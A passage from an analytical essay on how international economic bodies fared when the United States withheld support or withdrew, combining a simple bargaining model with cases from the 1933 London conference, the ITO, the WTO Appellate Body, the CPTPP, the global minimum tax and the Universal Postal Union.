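| 4 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
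| 3 or fewer | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Once all nine have signed, the leader has 34.5, nearly three times what it had in the forum, while the total for all ten states has fallen from 120 to 90. The first four states to leave get more than the 6 they would have had if everyone had stayed, and the last four get less. A government that expects the others to leave therefore has a reason to sign early, and may accept less than 8 to be sure of doing so.

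The leader does even better if it can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, because each offer then needs to be only slightly better than staying. The forum had been giving its nine members 54 in total. Six such offers, together worth a little over 21, would leave it with three members who gain nothing from it. Members can prevent this if they can bind themselves to stay, because the leader would then have to offer each of them more than 6.

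A general rule would also take away much of the leader's advantage. If the leader had to give every state the same terms, as the most-favoured-nation principle requires in trade, the offer of 8 would apply to all nine, and they would get 72 in total instead of 55.5. One-to-one talks let the leader make each state a separate offer and lower it as the alternatives get worse.

Strong states can also weaken the other side's alternatives to a deal before talks begin. Keohane describes how the United States, during and just after the Second World War, controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and strengthened its hold on Middle Eastern oil. Both steps made it harder for Britain to resist American plans for the postwar economy. Gruber (2009) argues more generally in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* that the states least unhappy without an agreement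 have the most say over its terms. A smaller state's position improves if a second power is willing to offer it a deal.

One drawback of bilateral deals is the number required. Ten states need 45 agreements to connect every pair, and Stone and his co-authors note that large countries have accepted some free riding in world trade because doing everything bilaterally would be too burdensome. But most of that burden falls on the smaller states, since the leader needs only nine agreements to reach all of them.

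A leader may also settle for a small-group arrangement. In Stone and his co-authors' model, the leading state chooses its partners and how much effort to demand from them, knowing that some will refuse if it demands too much. A very large leader picks a few partners and demands a lot from them, while a smaller one gathers a wider group that commits to less. But the large leader in the model also builds institutions, which fits the United States in 1945 better than in 2026.

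The damage in the table comes from requiring states that sign a deal to leave the forum. If they could sign and stay, each would keep its 6 and split the full 10 with the leader. The leader would then get 5 from each, or 45 in all, more than the 34.5 it gets from exclusive deals. In this model, a leader that wanted only the best bargains would let its partners stay in the forum. It would demand that they leave only if it wanted the forum to fail, perhaps because it feared the rules the others might agree on without it.

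### When the leader holds an essential input

So far the leader's contribution has been larger than the others' but of the same kind. An essential input is different because the other contributions are worth little without it. For example, skilled testers with good methods can learn very little about a model they cannot access.

The example can include this if the gain from each unit is multiplied by a factor *a*, the share of the necessary access that remains after the leader has left. Each of *n* smaller states then has a net gain of *an* − 3. If *a* is 1, access is intact and nine states gain 6 each, as before. If *a* is 0.5, nine states gain 1.5 each, and at least seven must take part for any of them to gain. If *a* is one third, all nine together only break even. If *a* is 0, every member loses 3, however large the group is.

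New members can make up for partial access, since the forum needs more than 3/*a* members. When *a* is 0.25, for example, thirteen smaller states would each have a small net gain. But when *a* is 0, recruitment does not help, and the members have to find another source of access. Even a modest source might help them more than several new members would.

Lower access also makes the forum much easier to break up. When *a* is 0.5, the remaining six gain nothing from the forum once only three have left, and the leader can bring about those departures with final offers worth slightly more than 3 in total. With full access, it had to offer more than 21. A leader that controls access can therefore reduce it first and then negotiate with much smaller offers. How low *a* would fall for AI depends on how much control the host state has over models and chips.

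Economists have studied a related distinction since *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) questioned the practice of adding up contributions to a public good. Contributions to some goods do add up, as in the first version of the example. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, just as a flood wall protects a city only up to the height of its lowest stretch. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. If several laboratories are looking for the same vaccine, the one that succeeds supplies them all.

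The effect of the leader's departure depends heavily on the kind of good the forum produces. If it were a best-shot good, only the leader's 6 units would matter. Each participant would get 3 with the leader and lose 2 without it, so the nine would have no reason to continue. If it were a weakest-link good that needed every state, any state could reduce the total to zero by refusing, so a small state's refusal would do as much harm as the leader's. Hirshleifer later described the cases in between by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving more weight to the smaller ones.

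An essential input does not quite match any of these, because it gives one particular state a veto regardless of how much the others contribute. A veto that everyone shares can encourage cooperation. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, people chose their contributions one after another. Free riding was lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods, as theory predicts. A participant who holds back from a weakest-link good also lowers the result for itself. The holder of an essential input has the same power over the result, but it may not mind a poor one if it has a better deal elsewhere.

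*Transnational Public Goods* (2001) concludes that suitable rules can increase cooperation on goods that resemble either the weakest-link or the best-shot type. For the weakest-link type, participants can have reason to follow such rules without outside enforcement. But the analysis starts from identical participants, so it leaves out the case of a state that the others cannot replace.

### Repetition, reputation and domestic politics

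The example covers a single round, but real forums meet year after year, which should make members harder to lure away. A state that stays in the forum of nine gets 6 each round, so after two rounds it has 12, more than a one-time offer of 8. The leader would have to offer a continuing benefit or persuade members that the forum will not last. Repetition can also keep states contributing when they could free ride. In the version where everyone benefits, one of nine contributors can save 2 by skipping a round, but if the other eight then stop contributing for good, it loses 6 in every later round.

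The leader's reputation matters because the leader may not keep its word. Suppose a state that leaves the forum cannot return, and gets nothing if the leader breaks the deal. It should then turn down an offer of 8 unless it thinks the leader is at least 75% likely to deliver. Doubt about the leader protects a forum much better at the start than near the end. When only four members remain, staying is worth 1 and the offer is 5.5, so a state would gain on average by accepting even if it thought the leader was only 20% likely to deliver.

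Keohane thought reputation restrains governments more reliably than punishment, because punishment also harms the government that imposes it. By the time he wrote, members of the world trade regime had used its provisions for retaliation only once, with little effect. A bad reputation hurts the offender directly, but it restrains only a government that expects to need new agreements.

The example also treats each state as a single decision-maker with a fixed idea of its interests. But a government may leave a forum because hostility to international bodies is popular with its voters, even if the country as a whole loses by leaving. It may also stay for the sake of one ministry or industry. Keohane describes a government pressed by makers of nuts and bolts to restrict imports, at the risk that other countries will close their markets to its semiconductors. Elections can also reverse a departure,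 and powerful states have often rejoined organisations they had left. If members think a return is likely, they have a reason to keep a forum going through years when it brings them little or nothing.

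## Economic bodies that lost their main function

In the past century, the United States has withheld support that three economic bodies needed. It rejected a currency agreement at the London Economic Conference of 1933, never ratified the charter of the International Trade Organization (ITO), and blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's (WTO) court of appeal until the court could no longer hear cases. The conference failed and the ITO never opened. The WTO still operates, but a government that loses a case there can now avoid the ruling.

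### The London Economic Conference of 1933

Sixty-five governments sent delegates to London in June 1933 to look for a way out of the Depression. Many of these governments had been protecting their own economies at their neighbours' expense. In May, President Franklin D. Roosevelt had said the conference's tasks were to stabilise currencies, make trade freer and raise prices.

A government that cut a tariff by ten percentage points could cancel most of the benefit to foreign exporters by letting its currency fall by a similar amount. Governments therefore had little reason to exchange tariff cuts until they knew what would happen to exchange rates.

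According to the encyclopedia entry *London Economic Conference of 1933*, France had already rejected an American offer on currencies and demanded a permanent agreement. After the conference opened, negotiators at the Bank of England worked on a temporary agreement instead, and the bankers thought they were close to one.

Roosevelt ended those hopes on 3 July. In his *Wireless to the London Conference* (1933), he dismissed the plan as a "purely artificial and temporary experiment" that would affect only a few countries. He argued that a sound economy at home mattered more than the exchange rate, and he wanted a dollar that would buy the same amount a generation later. He still called permanent stabilisation the broad purpose, but said it should wait until most governments had balanced their budgets. The French government also wanted permanent stabilisation, but it wanted a currency agreement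 first.

The talks broke down within days. Time magazine reported that the conference secretariat warned stenographers and pages that their jobs might not last the week. Roosevelt asked his secretary of state, Cordell Hull, whether a ten-day recess would help, and Hull replied that the conference must either close or carry on properly. It lasted until 27 July without reaching a general agreement on currencies or tariffs (date from the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, Diplomatic Papers, 1933, General, Volume I*).

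It is less clear that Roosevelt caused the wider failure. *‘The Fetishes of So-Called International Bankers’* (2008), a history of central bank cooperation before the conference, says only that he "allegedly" doomed it. Preparations had begun in the autumn of 1932, before he took office. Toye, in *The International Trade Organization*, thinks that governments in 1933 lacked the capacity and political will to cooperate on a global scale. An earlier attempt at a tariff truce through the League of Nations had failed, mainly because protectionism grew after the crash of 1929. The United States had raised its tariffs in 1930, and Britain had extended its system of trade preferences within the empire.

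American conduct explains the loss of the currency agreement better than it explains the failure on trade. No agreement to steady the main currencies could work without the dollar, so Roosevelt's refusal was enough to end the proposed one. Even if he had accepted, the delegates would have had only a temporary arrangement, with most of the tariff dispute unresolved.

### The International Trade Organization

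The United States was the main promoter of the ITO, a proposed UN agency to regulate trade, so its later refusal is more surprising. In November 1947 delegates from 56 countries met in Havana to finish the charter. They agreed on the text in March 1948, and 53 countries signed (54 according to *From GATT to WTO*).

Besides tariffs, the charter had rules on import quotas, foreign investment and agreements to stabilise commodity prices. It also let governments refer disputes to the International Court of Justice for a binding decision.

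American negotiators won those signatures with concessions that later hurt the charter at home. Most countries in Havana considered themselves underdeveloped and wanted to protect new industries with import quotas. The Americans agreed that the ITO would approve such quotas automatically under certain conditions, for example if the industry had started between 1939 and 1948. They also dropped their demand for weighted voting, so each country would have had one vote. American businesses had asked for protection of their investments abroad, but they thought the clauses other governments would accept were too weak.

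Truman (1949) asked Congress to authorise membership, but Congress never voted on it. As Toye explains, protectionists feared a "superstate" that would override American sovereignty, while free-trade groups such as the National Association of Manufacturers thought the charter allowed too many exceptions. Some trade unions also opposed it. The charter's strongest supporters in the State Department had left the government after Havana.

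Clair Wilcox, one of the administration's negotiators, privately told advisers that the charter was "very one-sided" in America's favour, because it mostly banned things that other countries did and the United States did not. Saying so in public might have helped in Congress, but it would have alienated the other governments that still had to ratify.

The Korean War began in June 1950 and occupied Congress. That November, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the cabinet that the ITO bill had "gotten nowhere in Congress" and proposed dropping it, according to notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Tuesday, November 21, 1950* (1950). Another official, John Steelman, suggested that Acheson might trade the ITO away for votes to renew the president's power to negotiate tariffs. In December, less than three years after Havana, the administration announced that it was dropping the bill.

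The other governments had mostly waited to see what the United States would do. The ITO's Interim Commission did not meet in 1950, and its executive committee met once, to discuss loans from the UN, according to the British parliamentary record, Hansard's *HC Deb 30 January 1951 vol 483 cc96-7W* (1951). Britain then decided not to ratify either. *Trade Charter Discarded* (1951), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, argued that without the United States the ITO "could have no real meaning".

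American inaction was the immediate cause of the charter's failure, but Congress was not solely to blame. The exceptions that turned American opinion against the charter were needed to get poorer countries to sign it. A charter strict enough to satisfy the manufacturers might have failed in Havana instead. Britain had also become less committed after a currency crisis in 1947, when it warned that it could not follow some of the rules for the time being.

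Governments still had the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 of them had negotiated in Geneva in 1947 as a stopgap until the ITO opened. The United States could keep the GATT more easily because it was not a treaty and relied on the tariff-cutting powers that Congress had first given the president in 1934 for bilateral deals. The GATT was also less demanding for members, which could easily ignore its voluntary procedure for settling disputes.

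The GATT then governed world trade for more than four decades. In its early years it concentrated on industrial tariffs, which did little for poorer countries because many had few industrial goods to export. Toye thinks the ITO might have attracted more of these countries and reduced inequality, though he calls this speculative because governments disagreed about what its charter meant.

### The WTO's court of appeal

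The WTO replaced the GATT in 1995 and made dispute settlement binding. A government that believes another has broken the rules first asks for talks. If the talks fail, a panel hears the case and issues a ruling, which either side can appeal to the Appellate Body. This court has seven seats and needs at least three judges to hear an appeal. The panel's ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending.

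Members appoint the judges by consensus, so any one government can keep a seat empty. The United States refused to approve replacements as the judges' terms expired, and in December 2019 the court fell below three judges, according to the encyclopedia entry *Appellate Body*. The last judge's term ended in 2020. This loss was much slower than the one in London, and it was foreseeable because the terms had fixed dates.

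The American complaints are about how the judges did their work. METI, Japan's economy ministry, lists five of them:

- missing the 90-day deadline for deciding appeals
- letting judges finish cases after their terms had ended
- giving opinions on questions that the dispute did not require
- reviewing the meaning of members' domestic laws
- treating earlier appeal rulings as precedent

These complaints have continued under successive presidents, and the Biden administration kept blocking appointments. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 of the WTO's 166 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the members start filling the vacancies. The United States refused again and cited 56 examples of the court exceeding its powers, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

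The American block is the direct cause of the court's paralysis, since nearly 80% of members have asked for the block to end. The wider membership shares some responsibility because it failed to agree on reforms that might have satisfied the United States. Members missed their own deadline of the end of 2024 for reforming dispute settlement. Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe report in Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) that members still disagree even about what needs reforming. Perhaps no reform would have satisfied the United States, since the paper it circulated on the subject in 2023 made no proposals.

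A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a court that cannot hear the case. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". Sources disagree on how many there have been. *Appellate Body* attributes to the WTO a figure of 32 by April 2025, two of them by the United States. The director of the WTO's legal division gave 25 in September 2026, with four in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). A running total cannot fall, so the two counts must use different definitions. For example, the lower one may leave out cases that the governments later settled.

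The United States has itself appealed to the Appellate Body that it keeps from functioning. On 30 January 2026 a panel upheld a Chinese complaint about American tax credits that favoured domestic products. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States appealed on 24 February, at the same meeting where it blocked new judges for the 95th time. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) argues that the case shows how governments demanding stricter subsidy rules for others can break the existing ones "without meaningful consequence".

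Governments that want the court back have done the same. The EU and Indonesia both appealed against parts of a ruling on steel duties in November 2025. Once some governments can escape a ruling, the others have less reason to accept one that goes against them, though many still let the panel's decision stand.

### The interim appeal arrangement

In April 2020, a little over four months after the court stopped working, the EU and a group of other members set up a substitute called the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its participants agree in advance to send appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten. The arrangement relies on an existing WTO rule that allows arbitration, so its founders did not need American consent.

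The arrangement now has 62 participants, including China, Japan, Britain, Canada and Brazil. The European Commission puts their share of world trade at 60.4%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. That figure probably overstates the share of disputes the arrangement could settle, because both sides must belong to it. If participants traded with everyone in proportion to size, about 36% of world trade (60.4% of 60.4%) would be between two participants. The actual share may be higher because neighbours trade more with each other, but some of that trade is within the EU and does not lead to WTO disputes.

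Participants have had few chances to use it. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* identifies two disputes between 2020 and 2022 in which an appeal went to arbitration, and describes the sample as too small for firm conclusions. The low number need not mean failure, since a government may settle earlier if it knows it cannot block a ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that no longer hears cases.

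The arrangement cannot help against a government that stays out. According to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (EEAS, 2026), the EU repeatedly invited Indonesia to join or to accept similar terms for their disputes. Indonesia instead appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. The United States also remains outside, so the arrangement gives participants no added protection when they have a complaint about American tariffs.

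### Bilateral tariff deals and the Yaoundé conference

Since 2025 the United States has raised tariffs on most of its trading partners and negotiated lower rates with them one at a time. It reached such deals with Britain, Japan and the EU that year. Charging partners different rates conflicts with the most-favoured-nation principle. The WTO's annual report lists the erosion of that principle among its main problems, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

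A government's alternatives affect its trade talks, as bargaining theory predicts. India's negotiations with the United States had been stalled for months when India concluded a trade agreement with the EU in early 2026. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Middle Powers are setting the table*, the EU agreement helped the American deal move ahead quickly afterward.

Brazil has taken its dispute over US tariffs to the WTO. The United States charges an additional 25% on most Brazilian goods and a further 12.5% over allegations about forced labour. Brazil asked for a panel on 24 November 2026, and the United States objected. An objection can only delay a panel, because WTO rules require one to be set up at the second request. But if Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

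The WTO's ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026 and left without a general declaration or agreement on their main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). A ban on tariffs for electronic transmissions, such as software downloads and streamed films, also lapsed after 28 years because governments could not reach the consensus needed to renew it.

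Each side blamed the other for this. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) reports that the United States first wanted a permanent ban and refused a short extension, while Brazil would not accept much more than two years. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members supported. Third World Network (2026), a campaign group critical of American trade policy, treats the conference as proof that a single member, the United States, can prevent results.

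The positions on the ban were therefore less than three years apart at the end. If the American account is right, the leading state sided with the large majority this time, and two other governments blocked agreement.

Smaller groups achieved more. Sixty-six members began interim use of an electronic commerce agreement that permanently bans the same tariffs, and more countries joined the appeal arrangement, according to BusinessEurope's *14th WTO Ministerial fails to deliver key business priorities* (2026).

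### How much of the WTO still works

Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the head of the WTO, calls it a "myth" that the system no longer functions. In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), she points out that members still raise concerns in WTO committees and bring cases to its panels. She has also stressed that most world trade still follows WTO terms. The organisation put the share at about 72% in 2025, down from about 80% before that year's tariff increases.

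The 72% is good evidence that the rules have stayed in use without the court, but it does not show how much of that trade depends on them. Many governments would keep their tariffs low anyway because their industries need imported parts. The eight-point fall in one year also shows how quickly a large importer can change the figure.

Members launched 13 disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before. *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) reports that this was the highest number in six years. On average, though, members have launched far fewer disputes since 2019 than before. The WTO's case numbers had reached roughly 590 by the end of 2019, or about 24 a year, and rose by 55 between then and October 2026, or about 8 a year. The annual number varied widely even before 2019, so the loss of the court may not explain the whole fall.

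IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* finds that panels also still give the old court's precedents about as much weight as they did when it was operating, and suggests that this may be why governments still trust the panels. The WTO has therefore kept much of its influence over what the rules mean but has lost its power to make an unwilling government obey. The loss matters most to countries too small to retaliate on their own.

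### Consent, consensus and fallback procedures

Each body had a function that could not work without American consent, but the consent took a different form each time.

| Body | What needed American consent | How members decided | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| London conference | A currency agreement that included the dollar | Negotiation among the main currency powers | None |
| ITO | American membership | Each country ratified for itself | The GATT, already agreed |
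| WTO court of appeal | The appointment of judges | Consensus of all members | None at first, then arbitration among participants |

Only the WTO case depended on a formal consensus rule. A majority vote would have filled the court, but it could not have made Roosevelt steady the dollar or Congress approve the ITO. Majority voting helps when members can carry out a decision without the leading state, but much less when that state must supply something, such as its currency or access to its market.

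WTO members appointed judges by consensus for two decades without paralysis, because no government wanted to block the court badly enough to accept the criticism. The United States eventually did, and the treaty gave the other members no way around the block. A rule that kept judges in office until members chose their successors would have removed most of the power to block. The ban on tariffs on electronic transmissions had the same weakness, and would have survived if it had continued by default.

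The two fallbacks involved opposite compromises. The GATT kept the United States by requiring less of every member. It was also already in place when the ITO failed, so governments did not have to negotiate a replacement while the larger project collapsed. The appeal arrangement is stricter and works without the United States, but it cannot bind the United States, whose refusal made it necessary.

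The AI summits most resemble the London conference, which also had no treaty or permanent staff. The summits would have few standing procedures to fall back on if the United States withheld something the other governments needed.

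## Economic bodies that carried on without the leading state, or changed their rules to keep it

Eleven governments put a Pacific trade agreement into force after the United States abandoned it in January 2017. Nine years later, 147 countries and territories agreed to exempt American companies from much of a global minimum tax so that the rest of the tax could stay in place. The first response is continuation, in which the other members go on without the leading state, and the second is accommodation, in which they change the rules to keep that state or win it back. The forum keeps operating in both cases, but members that continue lose whatever the leading state contributed, while members that accommodate it give up part of what they had agreed.

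### The Trans-Pacific Partnership after the American withdrawal

Twelve countries around the Pacific signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2016 to lower tariffs and set common rules on subjects such as patents, foreign investment and government purchasing. The treaty could take effect only if countries with at least 85% of the group's combined output ratified it. The American economy was larger than the other eleven put together, so the treaty could not take effect without American ratification.

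Japan convened the remaining ministers to see what they could save. A Canadian official later told parliament that they did not want to "let all the good work go to waste", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. They wrote a short new treaty, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which keeps almost all of the old text. The members replaced only four articles, including the one on entry into force, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2020). The new version needed six ratifications and set no minimum share of output. Australia supplied the sixth on 31 October 2018, and the agreement took effect on 30 December, less than two years after the American withdrawal.

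The eleven also suspended 22 provisions of the old text. Of the 20 listed in November 2017, 11 concerned intellectual property, according to IP-Watch's *TPP texts show suspended IP provisions* (2017). One had required governments to protect the makers of biologics (medicines derived from living cells) for at least eight years, or for five years with other measures. Another had set copyright at the author's life plus 70 years, and a third had lengthened patents to make up for delays at patent offices. Outside intellectual property, the members suspended rules that let foreign investors take a government to arbitration for breaking an investment contract.

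The Canadian official explained that governments had made many of these concessions to the United States in one-to-one talks, in exchange for access to the American market. Once the United States left, those governments were getting nothing in return.

### Why the eleven suspended provisions instead of deleting them

The members disagreed about how many provisions to keep. Some wanted to suspend very few, so that the United States could easily return. A few wanted the suspended provisions to come back automatically if it did, as the same official recalled on openparliament.ca. Others wanted to remove the provisions altogether. The members agreed to suspend them and to restore any only by unanimous consent, which let both camps sign.

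CSIS's *From TPP to CPTPP* describes the suspensions as an attempt to make it easier for the United States to rejoin, an idea Trump had floated at Davos in January 2018. But the consensus requirement made a return harder, because the United States would have to bargain again for provisions it had already won, and any member could refuse. The Canadian official expected the United States to ask for those provisions and further concessions, and said there was no fast track for its return.

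Suspension was also quicker than renegotiating. Many of the eleven wanted to revise the treaty to satisfy voters at home, but they did not change their tariff commitments to one another, according to the Asian Trade Centre's *From 11 to 12 Again?*. If one government had taken back a tariff cut, the others would have had reason to do the same.

The suspended provisions give some idea of what the agreement lost in substance without the United States. R Street Institute's *Free trade without American characteristics* finds that some of them had served narrow American interests and that the agreement is better without them. Many others would have opened markets further, but the remaining members would accept them only as part of a deal with the United States.

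### Growth and economic effects of the CPTPP

Britain joined the CPTPP as its twelfth member in December 2024. On 27 November 2026 the members agreed to open accession talks with the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and the Philippines, according to SGGP's *CPTPP launches accession talks with UAE, Indonesia, Philippines* (2026). They also agreed to set up a support office, temporarily in Japan. Until then the agreement had no permanent secretariat. Its survival without one is unusual, given the link Debre and Dijkstra found between large staffs and survival. Its obligations legally bind each member, so it may depend less on staff than a body that mainly holds meetings.

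Costa Rica had substantially concluded its accession talks in May 2026, according to Gulf News' *UAE eyes entry into Pacific trade pact covering 12 economies* (2026), but La Nación's *Mientras Costa Rica frenó su ingreso, ocho países avanzan* reports that it has since put its entry on hold. China and Taiwan have both applied. Every member must approve a newcomer, so any one member can block either application.

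The members have also begun to act together in other forums. At the Yaoundé conference in March 2026, they and the EU issued a joint declaration calling for WTO reform. Their combined share of world trade is 30%, according to Emerson's *A ‘Middle Power Coalition’ and why this has become a global necessity* (2026).

Estimates of the economic effect come mostly from models. In *Going It Alone in the Asia-Pacific*, Petri, Plummer and colleagues (2017) predicted significant gains for the eleven even without the United States. They also found that the eleven would gain more from an agreement among themselves than from bilateral deals with the United States. If five more interested Asia-Pacific economies joined, the worldwide gains would rival those expected from the original treaty, so the gains from the eleven alone would fall well short of that level.

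Comparing membership with bilateral deals helps explain why no other member left. If the model in the earlier invented example is right, staying was worth more than the leading state's likely offer. A member could also have both, because the CPTPP doesn't stop it from signing a separate agreement with the United States.

Petri and colleagues made their forecast before the agreement took effect, and trade figures since then are a poor test of it. Vietnam's trade with other members rose by 11.9% in 2025 to $124.5 billion, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam advances CPTPP agenda as 2026 Chair* (2026), but that figure includes trade that would have grown without the agreement. No one can measure what the United States would have added, because the original treaty never took effect.

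### American experts in the League of Nations' economic work

The League of Nations is an older and less complete example of a body that carried on without the leading state. The US Senate refused to approve the treaty that founded the League, so the United States never joined, but Americans still took part in much of its economic and financial work. Jeremiah Smith, a Boston lawyer, supervised Hungary's finances for the League from 1924 to 1926 as part of an international rescue loan. An American delegation attended the League's World Economic Conference in 1927. In the 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation paid for research by League economists, and in 1940 part of the economic staff moved to Princeton, New Jersey, to escape the war.

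In 1928 government experts, including Americans, met under the League of Nations and wrote model treaties to stop two countries from taxing the same income. Governments later based many bilateral tax treaties on these models, which they could do without joining any organization. To take part in the drafting, the experts needed only their knowledge and their governments' permission to attend.

American experts could not, however, commit their country to anything, including the tariff truce that the League failed to arrange. Technical participation kept the United States in touch with the League's research, but it did not replace membership when the work required a government to change policy.

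### How the global minimum tax works

In 2021 more than 130 countries, including the United States, agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The OECD brokered the deal. If a company pays less than 15% somewhere, a government may charge a top-up tax to make up the difference. Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) describes three such taxes:

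- The country where the company earned the profit can collect a domestic top-up tax, and has the first claim.
- If it does not, the country where the parent company is based can collect the money under the income inclusion rule.
- If the parent's country does not act either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

If a group earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, the top-up to the 15% minimum is $10 million, leaving aside the scheme's allowance for payroll and equipment. A low-tax country gains little by waiving the top-up, because another government will collect the money.

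The undertaxed profits rule was a safeguard against a state staying out of the scheme. If the United States did not tax its own companies' low-taxed foreign profits, European and Asian governments could, so the scheme did not need American consent to reach American companies. The US government objected to this and called the rule extraterritorial, meaning that other governments were taxing profits outside their proper reach.

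### From the American withdrawal to the side-by-side deal

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump declared that the tax deal had "no force or effect in the United States". Congress then drafted section 899, a retaliatory measure in a large budget bill. It would have heavily taxed income going from the United States to countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule to American companies.

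The threat worked within months. Bruegel reports that Congress suspended the measure only after France and Germany accepted the American demands in June 2025. On 28 June the G7 finance ministers announced that they would exempt US-based groups from two of the three top-up taxes. The EU could have argued that changing its tax law required the consent of all its members, but it gave way because it feared retaliation.

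The wider membership accepted the exemption on 5 January 2026. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) describes it as available to groups whose parent is in an "eligible jurisdiction" that already has adequate minimum taxes. However, only the United States qualified that day, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026). The arrangement is called the side-by-side system because the American minimum tax operates alongside the global one.

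American groups have been exempt from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule since 1 January 2026, but they still have to pay domestic top-up taxes (EY, 2026). The stated reason for the exemption is that American law already taxes their domestic and foreign profits robustly enough.

The American rules are looser, however. They apply a minimum rate of 14% to a company's average tax rate on foreign profits worldwide, instead of to its rate in each country. If the group in the example earns another $100 million in a country that taxes it at 25%, its average rate is 15%, so the United States collects no top-up. Only the low-tax country itself may then collect the $10 million.

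A second concession in the package lets governments grant some tax breaks without triggering a top-up, as long as the breaks relate to real activity and stay under a cap, such as 5.5% of payroll. Bruegel thinks this mainly protects American subsidiaries of foreign companies that benefit from US research credits. It also warns that poorer countries may again feel pressure to compete for investment with tax breaks, which the minimum tax was supposed to discourage.

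### What the exemption costs and what survives

Estimates of the lost revenue differ widely. *A blank cheque?* (2025), by the British campaign group TaxWatch, estimated that American companies could escape about $40.5 billion of top-up taxes a year by 2026. It called this a "ball-park" figure and noted that no G7 government had published an estimate. Bloomberg Government's *US Tax Carveout Is a Good Step Toward Needed Cross-Border Work* argues that there would be little top-up tax to collect because American companies typically pay more than the minimum already.

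The second claim is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company can pay well above 15% on average and still pay very little in one country, which is the problem the global tax was meant to address. But the campaign group made its estimate before governments had settled the final terms, and the actual cost depends heavily on how many low-tax countries collect the top-up themselves. By January 2026, 46 jurisdictions had adopted a domestic top-up tax, including most of those with low or no corporate tax.

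The arrangement is also unfair between companies, because a French or Japanese group still faces all three taxes while an American competitor faces one. Armitage and Perez (2026), in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, suggest that this may encourage companies to locate in the United States. Funcas' *Global Minimum Tax in Flux* (2025) argues that the exemption undermines the principle of universality on which the scheme was based and risks leaving a patchwork of rules.

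The scheme has nevertheless kept operating. More than 60 countries had implemented it by August 2026, according to GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026). In September the members issued new guidance and a procedure for reviewing one another's laws, as Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026) reports. Ireland, where many American companies have their European headquarters, is writing the exemption into law while keeping its domestic top-up tax on the same companies, according to Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026). Governments are changing their tax laws to match what the members agreed, which is a sign that the scheme still has influence.

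The domestic taxes may be less secure than they look. Under the original rules, a low-tax country that waived the $10 million would have lost it to another government. This no longer applies to American groups, so the country could now waive the tax to attract them. The January package includes incentives to adopt domestic top-up taxes, which should discourage such waivers. The members have also promised to review whether the new arrangement keeps competition fair, with a stocktake due in 2029.

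### The Universal Postal Union

The Universal Postal Union (UPU), founded in 1874, sets the terms on which national post offices deliver one another's mail, including the fees they pay each other for delivery, called terminal dues. Under a system dating from 1969, developing countries paid less than rich ones. The first Trump administration complained that this made it cheap to send small parcels to American customers, especially from China. Peter Navarro, the White House trade adviser, put the cost to the US Postal Service at about $500 million a year.

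In October 2018, after talks had failed, the United States gave the required year's notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union. It promised to withdraw the notice if the members solved the problem, as *United States Remains in the Universal Postal Union* (2020) recounts. The union's head warned that it could collapse without the United States, according to Linn's Stamp News, and postal officials feared that its 192 members would have to negotiate rates in pairs, which would take 18,336 agreements.

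The members called a special congress in Geneva in September 2019. They had three options: to let every country set its own rates from 2020, to phase in that freedom while raising the existing rates faster, or to keep the current system with quicker increases. The United States preferred the first option, but said it could accept a slower schedule for others if it could set its own rates at once. On 24 September the congress rejected the first option in a secret ballot by 78 votes to 57, with 9 abstentions, according to CEP-Research's *UPU members reject US-backed option to shake up terminal dues* (2019).

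The next day the members approved a compromise with no votes against. Countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letter post a year could set their own rates from July 2020, and others could follow between 2021 and 2025. The terms protected low-volume developing countries from sudden increases. They also capped the American increases and required the United States to pay the union $40 million over five years, as CEP-Research's *USA will stay in UPU under “victory” compromise deal* reports. That is $8 million a year, or less than 2% of the loss Navarro had claimed. The United States revoked its notice in October.

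China supported the compromise despite bearing much of the cost. A Chinese postal official expected the country to pay almost three times as much in terminal dues, although it would also receive more for delivering foreign mail.

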